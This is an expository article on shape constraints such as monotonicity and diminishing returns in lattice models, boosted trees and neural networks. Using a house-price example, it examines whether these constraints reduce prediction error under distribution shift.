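# Shape constraints as regularisation under distribution shift

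## What are shape constraints and distribution shift?

A shape constraint is a rule about how a predictive model's output may change when its inputs change. For example, a model might estimate the sale price of a house from its floor area, its distance to the city centre, and the number of online reviews of the neighbourhood. The model's builder already knows that, other things being equal, a larger house should not get a lower estimate and a house farther from the centre should not get a higher one. A flexible model such as a neural network can break both rules because it learns only from sales records, which are noisy. Shape constraints restrict training to models that follow the rules.

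Statisticians had a book on fitting increasing curves by 1972, and Archer and Wang built what may be the first neural network with this kind of shape constraint in 1993. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016) surveyed nineteen earlier methods in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* and found no experiment with more than twelve features. Their team at Google trained lattice models, which interpolate between values in a learned look-up table, on up to sixteen features and hundreds of millions of examples. Most work on shape constraints under distribution shift builds on that project.

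### Rules for one feature

The most common constraint is monotonicity. *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Canini, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) defines a model f as monotonic in feature d if f(x) ≥ f(z) whenever input x has a higher value of d than input z and the two match on every other feature. Suppose the house model is monotonic in area and predicts €300,000 for 80 m², 5 km from the centre, with 40 reviews. It must then predict at least €300,000 for 90 m² at the same distance with the same number of reviews.

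Other constraints restrict how the slope changes. In the table, p(t) is the predicted price when one feature has the value t and the other two stay fixed. Each inequality must hold for every t and every step h > 0 within the feature's range. Prices are in thousands of euros.

| Constraint | Inequality | Predictions that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone increasing | p(t + h) ≥ p(t) | 50, 60, 70 m²: 200, 240, 240 |
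| Monotone decreasing | p(t + h) ≤ p(t) | 1, 2, 3 km: 400, 390, 350 |
| Concave | p(t + h) − p(t) ≤ p(t) − p(t − h) | 50, 60, 70 m²: 200, 240, 230 |
| Convex | p(t + h) − p(t) ≥ p(t) − p(t − h) | 1, 2, 3 km: 400, 360, 370 |
| Diminishing returns | increasing and concave, or decreasing and convex | 50, 60, 70 m²: 200, 240, 270; or 1, 2, 3 km: 400, 360, 340 |

The last row comes from Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*. Their example is a renter who strongly prefers 60 m² to 50 m² but cares less about the step from 90 m² to 100 m². Concavity is also useful without monotonicity, since it permits a single peak. Gupta and colleagues applied it to the length of internet domain names, because their experts believed that a name's value was concave in its length but not monotonic.

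These rules don't determine how steep a curve should be. For example, a model that predicts the same price for every house satisfies every row of the table. The constraints exclude wrong shapes, but the model still has to learn its predicted values from the data.

### All else held fixed

Each inequality compares two houses that differ in only one feature, so it can hold even when the raw records show the opposite trend. In many cities, small flats are near the centre and big houses are in the suburbs, so a 60 m² flat 1 km from the centre may sell for €400,000 and a 140 m² house 20 km out for €350,000. Average price in the records could well fall as floor area rises, but the constraint on floor area is still right because it compares houses at the same distance from the centre.

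What a constraint means depends on which features the model includes. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, point out that an extra bedroom need not raise the price of a house if its size is fixed, since the bedrooms get smaller. A rule that price never falls as the number of bedrooms rises would therefore be doubtful in a model that includes floor area, but it looks sensible in a model without it, because houses with more bedrooms are usually bigger.

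Economists call a comparison that changes one feature and holds the others fixed *ceteris paribus*. A constraint on such comparisons is weaker than joint convexity or joint concavity, which restrict the model along every straight line through the constrained features, including lines on which several features change together. The 2018 paper illustrates the difference with a party whose success depends on the number of guests and the number of bottles of wine. One may believe that each extra guest adds less than the last when the amount of wine is fixed, and that each extra bottle adds less than the last when the number of guests is fixed, without believing that returns must also diminish when each extra guest comes with an extra bottle.

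Suppose success is (guests × bottles)^(3/4). With 16 bottles, the first 16 guests raise the score from 0 to 64, and the next 16 raise it to about 108, a gain of 44. Returns to guests therefore diminish, and by symmetry so do returns to bottles. But increasing both together from 0 to 16 adds 64, while increasing both from 16 to 32 adds about 117, bringing the score to about 181. The function is therefore concave in each feature but not jointly concave. The lattice models of Gupta and colleagues impose the weaker constraint, concavity in each feature separately, while their constrained neural networks impose joint concavity whenever the constraint covers more than one feature. Gupta and colleagues found it harder to reason about when real problems warrant the joint version.

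### Rules for two features

Some knowledge concerns a pair of features. Range dominance requires that moving one feature over its whole range changes the output more than moving another over its own. For example, raising floor area from its minimum to its maximum must change the predicted price more than doing the same with the number of reviews. *Shape Constraints for Set Functions* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) brought the Edgeworth constraint into machine learning from economics. It requires the effect of one feature to grow as a second grows. If the house model also included the neighbourhood's average rating, the constraint could make the rating affect the predicted price more when it was based on more reviews.

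All of these rules describe the function without referring to any set of houses. Gupta and colleagues call a rule a shape constraint only if it has this property. A monotone model, for example, is monotone in every city. "Floor area must explain more of the variance in predicted prices than reviews do" is not a shape constraint, because a model could meet it in one city and break it in another where all houses are about the same size.

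### Overfitting, regularisation and error

A model overfits when it learns chance features of its training data along with the general pattern. Suppose two of the largest houses in the training data sold cheaply because their owners were in a hurry. A flexible model can bend its curve down to pass through those two sales, and it will then underprice other large houses.

Narayan and Zhao (2020), in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, give an example of this in which they trained a model to recommend coffee shops by distance alone. Between 5 and 20 km, where there were many examples, its ratings were sensible. Beyond that, it rated shops 30 km away above shops 20 km away. They attributed this to noise in the few distant examples. Smoothing the curve did not fix the problem, but constraining it to only fall with distance rules the problem out.

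Regularisation is any restriction or penalty that keeps a model from fitting such accidents. The usual kind penalises large coefficients or wiggly curves, and the builder has to tune the strength of the penalty on held-out data. The 2018 paper stresses that with a shape constraint, the only choice is whether to apply it. Narayan and Zhao call such constraints "semantic regularizers" because each one expresses a fact about the subject that a person can check.

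The 2020 paper tests shape constraints on weekly sales of 811 products. The models forecast a week's sales from the sales of the preceding two to ten weeks. As the history grew longer, the unconstrained model's error fell on the training data and rose on the test data, the usual sign of overfitting. Requiring that higher past sales never lower the forecast reduced the overfitting, and also requiring that recent weeks outweigh distant ones reduced it further. The training and test examples came from random splits of one dataset, so distribution shift does not explain the improvement.

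The error in that experiment is mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome. If a house price model misses three prices by 10, 10 and 40 thousand euros, its mean squared error is (100 + 100 + 1,600) / 3 = 600. Nearly all of that comes from the largest miss, so a constraint that prevents a few large errors can lower the mean squared error considerably even if it doesn't change most predictions.

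For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a house sells within a month, researchers often report accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, or AUC (area under the curve). Google's teaching page *ROC and AUC* explains that AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gets 1.0 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if they are all too high by the same amount, the mean squared error is worse but the AUC is unchanged.

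### Matched and shifted test data

Researchers test a model on data that were not used to train it. If they take 10,000 house sales from one city in one year, train on a random 8,000 and test on the other 2,000, both sets come from the same distribution. Such test data are called matched, or IID ("independent and identically distributed"). If they test on sales from the following year or from another city, the test data are shifted, or non-IID. The data that models are used on in practice are nearly always shifted to some degree.

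In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, the training sales might be mostly small flats near the centre and the test sales mostly family houses farther out, while any given house would still sell for the same price as before. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. If buyers start working from home, a 120 m² house 15 km out that used to sell for €300,000 might now sell for €340,000. A monotone constraint that price must not rise with distance from the centre still holds after this change unless buyers come to prefer the outskirts.

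The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is not always clear. Suppose the training population contains no house above 200 m², and the test data include one of 250 m². We cannot say whether the relation between features and price has changed for that house, because the training population has no relation at 250 m² to compare with. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that a standard measure of concept shift, which averages the gap between the old and new relations over the inputs, has no determinate value in this situation. Their replacement pairs each test input mainly with nearby training inputs and compares outcomes across the pairs. When an experiment uses test inputs outside the training range, meaning the region of input values that the training data cover, the claim that only the inputs have shifted is an assumption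 that the training data cannot confirm.

The training range can also have holes. Records may include many large houses and many central houses but no large central ones. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) create such holes by cutting connected regions out of the interior of a dataset, then test on the removed data. They use "diversity shift" for test data from an unseen region where the underlying process is unchanged.

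### The claim

The idea that shape constraints matter most under shift developed in a few papers from Google. In 2016, Canini and colleagues compared models on two test sets, one matched to the training data and one from a broader set of countries, and concluded that monotonicity had helped in "parts of the feature space that were sparser in the training data". In *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (2017), You, Ding and colleagues wrote that monotonicity "acts as a regularizer, improves generalization to test data". In one experiment, they trained on American data and tested on data from 20 other countries.

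Gupta and colleagues made the general claim in 2018, writing that shape constraints are "especially useful when there is domain shift between training and test distributions". The claim appears in their introduction without a citation or derivation. The 2020 paper repeats it in the abstract, introduction and conclusions, and cites the papers by Canini and You in support. Maya Gupta co-wrote all four papers.

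The claim has since become common, sometimes in a stronger form. TensorFlow's *Flexible, controlled and interpretable ML with lattice based models*, the documentation of Google's free software for building these models, says that domain knowledge helps a model "better extrapolate" to inputs the training data do not cover. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) criticises how researchers report the loss of accuracy from constraints, but acknowledges that constraints "buy extrapolation" and that accuracy on matched data does not measure this.

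These statements require different evidence. Testing whether a constraint lowers error on shifted data requires comparing the constrained model with its unconstrained counterpart, the same kind of model trained on the same data and features without the constraint. Testing whether it helps "especially" under shift also requires comparing the two models on matched data. Suppose the constraint cuts the house model's mean squared error from 900 to 850 on next year's sales. If it also cuts the error from 600 to 550 on matched sales, it is a good regulariser, but the improvement is not due to shift. If the matched error only falls from 600 to 595, the 2018 sentence has some support.

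## How is a constraint imposed, and does it hold where there are no training data?

A shape constraint can help on shifted data only if the model satisfies it there. Hard constraints restrict the model itself, so it satisfies them however it is trained. Soft constraints only penalise violations during training, so they don't guarantee that the model satisfies the constraint at unchecked inputs. Lattice models, boosted trees and several kinds of neural network can enforce monotonicity as a hard constraint, but their predictions differ a lot outside the training range.

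### Lattice models

A lattice model first passes each feature through a calibrator, a curve made of straight segments that meet at fixed values of the feature, called knots. Training determines the curve's height at each knot. In 2018, Gupta and colleagues placed the knots at quantiles of the training data and usually needed 5 to 50 per feature.

Let νₖ be the position of knot k and βₖ the height of the curve there. The calibrator is increasing if, for every k from 2 upwards,

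βₖ ≥ βₖ₋₁

and it is concave if no segment is steeper than the one before it, so that for every k from 3 upwards

(βₖ₋₁ − βₖ₋₂) / (νₖ₋₁ − νₖ₋₂) ≥ (βₖ − βₖ₋₁) / (νₖ − νₖ₋₁).

Diminishing returns requires both sets of inequalities. The knots don't move during training, so each inequality is linear in the heights. A few inequalities are enough to enforce the constraint at every input between the first knot and the last, because the slope is constant between neighbouring knots.

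Gupta and colleagues trained the calibrators by projection. The algorithm first takes ordinary gradient steps to fit the heights to a batch of 1,000 examples, ignoring the constraints. It then changes the heights to satisfy every inequality, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. Suppose a calibrator for floor area has three evenly spaced knots, whose heights after the gradient steps are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The drop from 0.6 to 0.5 breaks monotonicity, so the projection moves both heights to their average, giving 0.2, 0.55 and 0.55. The squared changes add up to 0.005, whereas raising the last height to 0.6 would give 0.01. If fitting the data keeps lowering the last height, the projection keeps the two heights equal, and the curve is flat where an unconstrained model's would dip.

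Heights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 increase but are not concave, since the second step is larger than the first. Projecting them onto the concavity constraint gives about 0.17, 0.37 and 0.57, which lie on a straight line.

After calibration, the model combines the features by interpolating in a table. Take floor area a and closeness to the centre c, both calibrated to run from 0 to 1. The smallest possible table has four values, here prices in thousands of euros:

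| | Small (a = 0) | Large (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Far (c = 0) | 150 | 300 |
| Central (c = 1) | 250 | 500 |

The predicted price is an average of the four values, weighted by how near the house is to each corner:

f(a, c) = 150(1 − a)(1 − c) + 300a(1 − c) + 250(1 − a)c + 500ac.

As a rises, the price rises at the rate (1 − c)(300 − 150) + c(500 − 250). This is a weighted average of the differences along the two rows, so it is never negative if neither difference is. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2016 that a table with any number of features is monotone in a feature exactly when its values never fall from one neighbour to the next in that feature's direction. The inequalities therefore exclude no monotone function that the table could represent. Simpler rules often do exclude some monotone functions. One such rule is to write f as a polynomial and require every coefficient to be positive.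 If the large central house were worth 375 instead of 500, the coefficient on ac would be −25 and the rule would exclude the function, even though it still increases in both features.

Other constraints can be imposed in the same way. The interpolation is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so an increasing table with a concave calibrator gives a concave response. The Edgeworth constraint that area matters more near the centre requires one more inequality, 500 − 250 ≥ 300 − 150.

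Monotonicity is difficult to impose on many features because the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of features. A table with two values per feature needs D × 2^(D−1) inequalities to be monotone in all D features, which is 4 for two features and 524,288 for sixteen. The 2018 models therefore averaged many small tables, each with a random subset of the features, and were trained with an algorithm that samples the table constraints instead of projecting onto all of them at once.

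The guarantee covers gaps within the range of the training data. Suppose the data contain no large central houses. Few examples then influence the value of such a house, 500, but the constraints still require it to be at least 300, the value of a large house far from the centre, and at least 250, the value of a small central one.

### Boosted trees

A decision tree sorts inputs by yes-no questions, such as whether the floor area exceeds 100 m², and gives the same value to every input that ends in the same group, or leaf. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. A sum of increasing functions is increasing, so the whole model is increasing if every tree is.

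Monotonicity used to be awkward to impose on deep trees, because one has to compare all pairs of leaves. The 2016 survey by Gupta and colleagues describes methods that pruned branches that violated the constraint after training, and another that trained many trees on random subsets of the data and kept one that happened to be monotone.

Modern software enforces a monotonic constraint while the tree grows. In LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, the user marks each feature 1 if the prediction may only rise as the feature rises, −1 if it may only fall, or 0 for no constraint. When the algorithm considers a split on a feature marked 1, it rejects the split if the side with the higher feature values would get the lower prediction.

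Later splits could still break the order, so the algorithm also bounds the leaves. The web page *Monotonic Constraints in LightGBM* explains the basic method with a split whose two sides have the values 0.3 and 0.6. Their midpoint, 0.45, becomes the maximum for every later leaf on the lower side and the minimum for every later leaf on the upper side. Suppose these values are prices in millions of euros for houses below and above 100 m². If a later split separates out small houses in the centre, and these average €500,000, the tree can predict at most €450,000 for them. This keeps their predicted price no higher than that of any house above 100 m², but it is stricter than monotonicity requires, since large houses in the centre may all cost far more than €500,000. LightGBM's documentation describes two slower methods, "intermediate" and "advanced", that restrict the leaves less.

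Bounded leaves guarantee monotonicity at every input, but they cannot give diminishing returns because a tree's prediction changes in steps. Just before a step up, a small increase in floor area adds nothing to the predicted price, and the next small increase adds a lot.

### Neural networks

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed function called an activation. If no weight is negative and the activation never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any of the layer's sums or outputs. The same holds for every later layer, so raising an input to the network cannot lower its prediction. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) contains this proof. Its networks obtain non-negative weights by squaring unrestricted numbers, so training needs no projection step to correct negative weights.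 Monotonicity then holds at every input, however far it lies from the training data.

With ReLU, the most popular activation, this method also makes the network convex. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope goes from 0 to 1 and never falls. Combining increasing functions whose slopes never fall gives another function of that kind. In the house model, each extra square metre would have to add at least as much to the price as the one before, so the model could not represent the renter with diminishing returns from the earlier example. The constrained networks that Gupta and colleagues built in 2018 also could not be monotone in a feature without being convex or concave in it.

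Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, measured how much unwanted convexity lowers the AUC on simulated risk-scoring data. Replacing ReLU with an S-shaped activation in a simple monotone network raised the AUC by up to 0.0096, but by less than 0.001 in several settings. The models of elastic materials in *Polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity via group symmetrization* (2026), by contrast, use non-negative weights deliberately to get functions that are both monotone and convex.

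The traditional remedy is an S-shaped activation such as the sigmoid, which is neither convex nor concave. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that these activations level off at both ends. Training slows where they are flat, and the network's output always stays within a fixed interval.

Joseph Sill's min-max network of 1998 avoids both problems. It computes

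f(x) = minⱼ maxₖ (aⱼₖ · x + bⱼₖ),

where every weight in aⱼₖ is non-negative. Each term in brackets is an increasing plane. Taking the maximum of several planes bends the surface upwards, and taking the minimum of several maxima bends it back down. For example, the price min(4x, 160 + 2x), in thousands of euros for x square metres, rises by 40 between 50 and 60 m² but only by 20 between 90 and 100 m². With enough planes, a min-max network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous monotone function. Researchers still use the idea: the networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) feed each maximum into a further monotone network before taking the minimum.

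Work since 2023 has made ordinary layered networks equally flexible. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) kept the weights non-negative but used three activations side by side: a convex function such as ReLU, its mirror image, and a bounded function. For ReLU, the mirror image is min(0, z), which rises to zero and then stays flat. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains in its summary of the method that all three activations are non-decreasing, so the network stays monotone.

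Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded activation is unnecessary. Passing z through the mirrored ReLU and then the ordinary one, as in max(0, min(0, z − 0.5) + 1), gives a step that is 0 up to z = −0.5, rises to 1 at z = 0.5 and stays there. Networks can build any monotone shape from such steps. Sartor and colleagues showed that four layers with non-negative weights and alternating activations can pass exactly through any finite set of points consistent with monotonicity.

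They also found a way to drop the restriction on the weights. Their layer applies the activation σ to the input x where the weight is positive and to −x where the weight is negative:

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and b is a constant. Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that increases with x. The layer is therefore monotone whatever the weights are, and standard training works without changes.

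When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, the choice among methods that guarantee the constraint seems to matter little. Sartor and colleagues compared nine of them on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, and accuracy ranged from 67.8% for min-max networks to 69.5% for their own design.

### Penalties in the loss

A penalty works with any differentiable model. During training, the algorithm minimises the prediction error plus γΩ, where γ is a weight chosen by the builder and Ω measures how badly the model h breaks the rule. The usual choice is

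Ω = average over the checked points of Σᵢ max(0, −∂h/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the features that should be increasing. A slope of 3 adds nothing to the penalty, and a slope of −2 adds 4. Since nobody can check every input, the result depends on the choice of points.

*Monotonicity Regularization* (Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) examined the two ways earlier researchers had chosen points at which to check the constraint. Some used only the training examples, which leaves the rest of the input space unchecked. Others drew points uniformly at random, but with many features nearly all such points lie close to the edge of the space, far from real data. In a ten-dimensional ball, for example, fewer than one random point in a thousand falls within half the radius of the centre.

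In one of their tests, on blog data with 280 features, the penalty on random points left violations at only 0.05% of random points, but at 79% of the test examples. Without any penalty, 76% of the test examples had violations, so the penalty did not reduce violations there.

Monteiro and colleagues proposed pooling training examples with random points, drawing pairs from the pool, and computing the penalty at a random position on the line between each pair. This fills the space between the data and the edges. They tested the method under covariate shift on simulated data, where the outcome truly increased with the constrained features and only the input distribution changed for the test set. In the largest version, which had 500 features, 100 of them constrained, the share of points with a violation was as follows:

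| Points used for the penalty | Violations at random points | Violations at shifted test points |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.98% | 90.01% |
| Random points | 0.02% | 19.90% |
| Training examples | 9.25% | 5.57% |
| Mixtures | 0.00% | 0.42% |

At 0.42%, mixtures came close to a monotone model but did not guarantee one. Making a model follow a true rule on shifted data also did not reliably make it more accurate there. With 500 features, the mixture penalty lowered the root mean squared error on the shifted test data from 0.146 to 0.134, but with 100, 200 and 400 features it raised the error slightly. Monteiro and colleagues concluded that the penalties had no significant effect on accuracy.

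Tan compared penalties with hard constraints on 128,724 pairs of inputs per model in which one member should have scored at least as high as the other. Models that were monotone by construction had no violations. Unconstrained models got 38.5% to 40.4% of the pairs wrong, and networks trained with a penalty got 34.5% to 35.6% wrong. Tan notes that a heavier penalty would have lowered both this rate and accuracy. The penalised networks' rate also depended on the kind of pair, and was 6% to 29% for pairs made by randomly changing an input.

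*DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) proposed a penalty that compares the model's predictions with a straight line. For each batch and each constrained feature, the algorithm fits a line to the predictions as a function of that feature, then sorts the examples by predicted value. Whenever the prediction rises by less than the line does between two neighbouring examples, the algorithm adds the squared shortfall to the penalty.

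This does not measure monotonicity as defined earlier, because the other features are not held fixed. Suppose the fitted line rises by €3,000 per square metre, and two neighbours in the sorted list are a house of 80 m² with a prediction of €300,000 and one of 100 m², farther from the centre, with €310,000. The line rises by €60,000 and the prediction by only €10,000, so the algorithm penalises the pair, although a monotone model could well produce it. The algorithm can also miss a real violation. Suppose two houses differ only in area, and the model predicts €310,000 for 100 m² and €290,000 for 120 m². Sorting puts the larger house first because its prediction is lower. From that house to the next, the line falls by €60,000 while the prediction rises by €20,000, so there is no shortfall to penalise.

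The method may still be a useful regulariser, since it discourages predictions that stray from a simple trend. On Chicago ride-hailing data, the best of five penalty weights lowered the mean squared error by up to 36%, with improvements in 19 of 20 combinations of network and feature. Salim and colleagues split the data at random, so they measured the improvement on test data from the same distribution as the training data, and it isn't evidence about monotone models.

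Checking a constraint at finitely many points can guarantee that it holds between them if the method adds a safety margin. *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines* (Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó, 2020) adds such a margin for kernel models, which predict by adding up smooth bumps. Suppose the price curve's slope can change by at most 0.4 within 5 m². If the slope is at least 0.4 at every point of a grid with 10 m² spacing, it cannot be negative anywhere in between. The method calculates the margin from the grid spacing and the size of the fitted function, and a finer grid needs a smaller margin.

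The builder can extend the grid beyond the training data, but the grid has to end somewhere. With the common Gaussian kernel, each bump fades to zero with distance, so predictions approach zero far from the data. A positive price curve must therefore fall eventually, and no training method can make such a model increase over all floor areas.

### Obeying the rule without extrapolating

TensorFlow's tutorial on lattice models gives their purpose as "to safeguard model behavior beyond the training data". The model clips any input outside the range set by the builder to the nearest end of that range. If the range for floor area ends at 200 m², the model predicts the same price for a 250 m² house as for an otherwise identical 200 m² house. This satisfies monotonicity, which only requires that the larger house not be cheaper.

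Setting a wider range does not solve the problem. The model's builder could put the last knot at 300 m², but if no training example lies above 200 m², the data do not determine the height at that knot. The constraint only requires it to be no lower than the height at 200 m².

Clipping can also break the other rules. Gupta and colleagues note that diminishing returns holds only above the bottom of the range. If the range starts at 30 m², the predicted price is flat from 10 to 30 m² and then climbs steeply, so the square metres just above 30 add more to the price than those below it.

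Tree predictions become constant beyond the training data for a different reason. If the highest split on floor area is at 190 m², all larger houses that fall on the same side of the other splits land in the same leaf and get the same prediction. Tan observed this in boosted trees, whose scores stopped changing when simulated exposures went far beyond the training data. The table compares the methods.

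| Model | Where monotonicity holds | Prediction as floor area keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice model | Everywhere | Flat beyond the set range |
| Boosted trees | Everywhere | Flat beyond the last split |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid activation | Everywhere | Levels off |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU activation | Everywhere | Ends in a straight line |
| Min-max network | Everywhere | Ends in a straight line |
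| Gaussian kernel model with safety margins | In a chosen bounded region | Returns to zero |
| Network with a penalty | No guarantee | May rise or fall |

Extending a curve beyond the training data at its last slope isn't necessarily more accurate than keeping it flat. Suppose a model predicts €470,000 for 180 m² and €500,000 for 200 m², the largest area in the training data. For 250 m², a flat continuation gives €500,000 and a sloped one gives €575,000. If such houses really sell for €540,000, the two errors are about equal. Monotonicity only rules out prices below €500,000, so it permits both predictions and would also permit €2 million. Adding a diminishing-returns constraint rules out prices above €575,000, because the curve may not get steeper. A lattice model that clips area at 200 m² predicts €500,000 for every larger house, which is the lowest price the two constraints allow.

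## Why would a constraint reduce error on shifted data?

A shape constraint may reduce error on shifted data by narrowing the set of functions that training can return. Many functions fit the training data about equally well but differ elsewhere, and training returns only one of them. If the true relation obeys a rule, the constraint removes functions that break it, which makes a bad choice less likely. This can help even when the rule is weak enough to permit both €500,000 and €2 million for the same house.

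A constraint cannot improve the best function available. Let F be the set of functions that the unconstrained counterpart can represent, C the subset that obeys the rule, and R(f) the error of function f on some test distribution. Then

min R(f) over F ≤ min R(f) over C,

because every function in C is also in F. This is true of matched and shifted data alike, so any improvement has to come from training picking a better function. With unlimited examples of every kind of input, a flexible model would find the true relation without help.

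### Models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar error on matched data. In one experiment, they built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly duplicate one another, so each model used a different random pick from every group of near-duplicates. The models were trained on British participants and did about equally well on other British participants, but their errors varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings. Choosing the model that did best on British participants would therefore have been little better than choosing at random for non-British ones.

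The researchers also trained 15 networks to predict kidney injury from hospital records, varying only the random seed and the type of network unit. On matched data, the networks' scores ranged from 34.6 to 36.6. When they changed the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. A network trained without the time of day did equally well on matched data, so relying on it had not improved the other networks' scores there.

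From cases like this, D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that a constraint should not reduce accuracy on matched data when the main problem is that many models fit equally well. It does reduce that accuracy when a misleading feature predicts the outcome in the training data. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. A model that uses the marks is more accurate on data that includes photographs of marked lesions, and a rule against using them would lower its accuracy on matched data but improve it on photographs without marks.

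D'Amour and colleagues did not test shape constraints, and a true rule only helps if it separates good models from bad ones. Monotonicity would not help in their simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a patient stays infectious. The values β = 0.5, D = 5 and β = 0.4, D = 10 both give 0.3, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. The paper shows two forecasts that fit the early data identically but have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The rule that the total number of people ever infected cannot fall does not rule out either forecast, because both already obey it. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside data on patients and social contacts.

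The selection argument also applies to other restrictions. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared LightGBM with a model that adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. On 40 datasets with parts of the training range removed, the smooth model lost less performance than LightGBM when tested on those parts (p = 0.006). The smooth model had no monotonicity constraint, so smoothness and additivity can help under shift too.

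### How much the rules pin down

Suppose we know that f(2) = 4 and f(5) = 7. The table gives the values f can take at two other points, one between 2 and 5 and one outside that range.

| | No rule | Increasing | Increasing and concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(3) | Any value | 4 to 7 | 5 to 7 |
| f(8) | Any value | At least 7 | 7 to 10 |

A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between two known points and on or below that line's extension. If f is increasing and concave, with f(2) = 4 and f(5) = 7, then f(3) is at least 5 and f(8) is at most 10. More data narrow the possible ranges. If we also know that f(4) = 6.5, then f(3) must be between 5.25 and 6, and f(8) must be between 7 and 8.5.

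These ranges assume that the known values are exact. A real model has to estimate them from noisy data, and errors in the estimates shift the ranges.

The ranges also get wider with more features. In a house model that is monotone in every feature, a training house sets a lower limit on the prediction for a test house only if it is no better on any feature, and an upper limit only if it is no worse on any. A training house that is larger but farther from the centre sets neither. If the features are independent, the chance that two random houses can be compared on every feature in the same direction is 1 in 2 with two features and 1 in 512 with ten. With many features, predictions in sparse regions therefore depend heavily on the rest of the model's structure, such as the small tables in a lattice ensemble.

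Monotonicity alone does not limit how much a function can change beyond the training range. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures how far apart two functions of the same kind can be at distance δ beyond the data if they agree everywhere on the data. The largest possible gap is 0 for linear functions and infinite for monotone functions. It is 2Lδ for functions whose slope is never steeper than L, because one function could rise at the full rate while the other falls.

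Combining the assumptions reduces the uncertainty further. If a function of one feature is increasing and no steeper than L, then over a distance δ above the data it cannot fall and can rise by at most Lδ, so monotonicity halves the uncertainty. If the function also has diminishing returns, its slope there cannot exceed the known slope s at the upper edge of the data, so the uncertainty is sδ.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, explain that extrapolation is impossible without some assumption about how the relation continues. They list monotonicity as one option but instead assume that slopes outside the training range are no more extreme than those inside it. Suppose that in training data covering 50 to 200 m², each extra square metre adds between €1,000 and €4,000 to the price, and that a 200 m² house costs €500,000. Under their assumption,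 a 250 m² house must cost between €550,000 and €700,000.

This assumption can conflict with diminishing returns. If the price curve keeps flattening as houses get larger, its slope beyond 200 m² may drop below €1,000, and the true price could be €540,000. Pfister and Bühlmann also give versions of their bounds that restrict higher derivatives, such as the rate at which the slope changes. However, data from inside the range cannot confirm any of these assumptions outside it.

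Shen and Meinshausen found one situation in which monotonicity is nearly enough to determine a function outside the training range. Statisticians usually model an outcome as g(X) + η, where noise is added to a function of the input. In this situation the outcome is instead g(X + η), where noise is added to the input before the function is applied. For example, recorded floor area might leave out attics, so that some houses listed at 200 m² sell like houses of 220 m². Their prices then contain information about the curve beyond 200 m². Shen and Meinshausen prove that if g is strictly monotone and smooth and the noise can be arbitrarily large, the distribution of outcomes inside the training range determines the distribution everywhere. If the noise is added after the function is applied, the uncertainty outside that range is still infinite. Even with a monotonicity constraint, a model cannot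 use this result if it learns only the average price at each floor area. It must learn the whole distribution of prices.

### How a loss becomes a gain

A constraint should matter most where examples are sparse, because noise distorts estimates more there. If the prices of similar houses have a standard deviation of €40,000, the average of n sales has an expected squared error of 1,600/n, with prices in thousands of euros. That is 8 for 200 sales and 800 for two. An unconstrained model is therefore more likely to break a true rule among rare houses, and correcting those violations can remove a lot of error.

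Among common houses, the constraint may do slight harm. The rule may be a little wrong, or the method may be stricter than the rule, as with LightGBM's basic limits on leaves. Suppose the constraint cuts the squared error by 2.0 in the sparse region and adds 0.05 everywhere else. If a share p of the test data lies in the sparse region, the mean squared error changes by

0.05(1 − p) − 2.0p = 0.05 − 2.05p.

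| Share of test data in the sparse region | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.05 |
| 1% | +0.03 |
| 2.4% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.57 |

If 1% of the houses in the training data lie in the sparse region, the constrained model looks slightly worse than the unconstrained one on matched data. In a new suburb where such houses make up 30% of sales, the same constrained model would look better.

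This calculation supports the 2018 claim that constraints help "especially" under domain shift, but only for some shifts. If the new data contain fewer rare houses than the training data, the constraint does worse than it did on matched data. The benefit should appear when the test data contain more inputs from regions where training examples are scarce and the unconstrained model breaks the rule.

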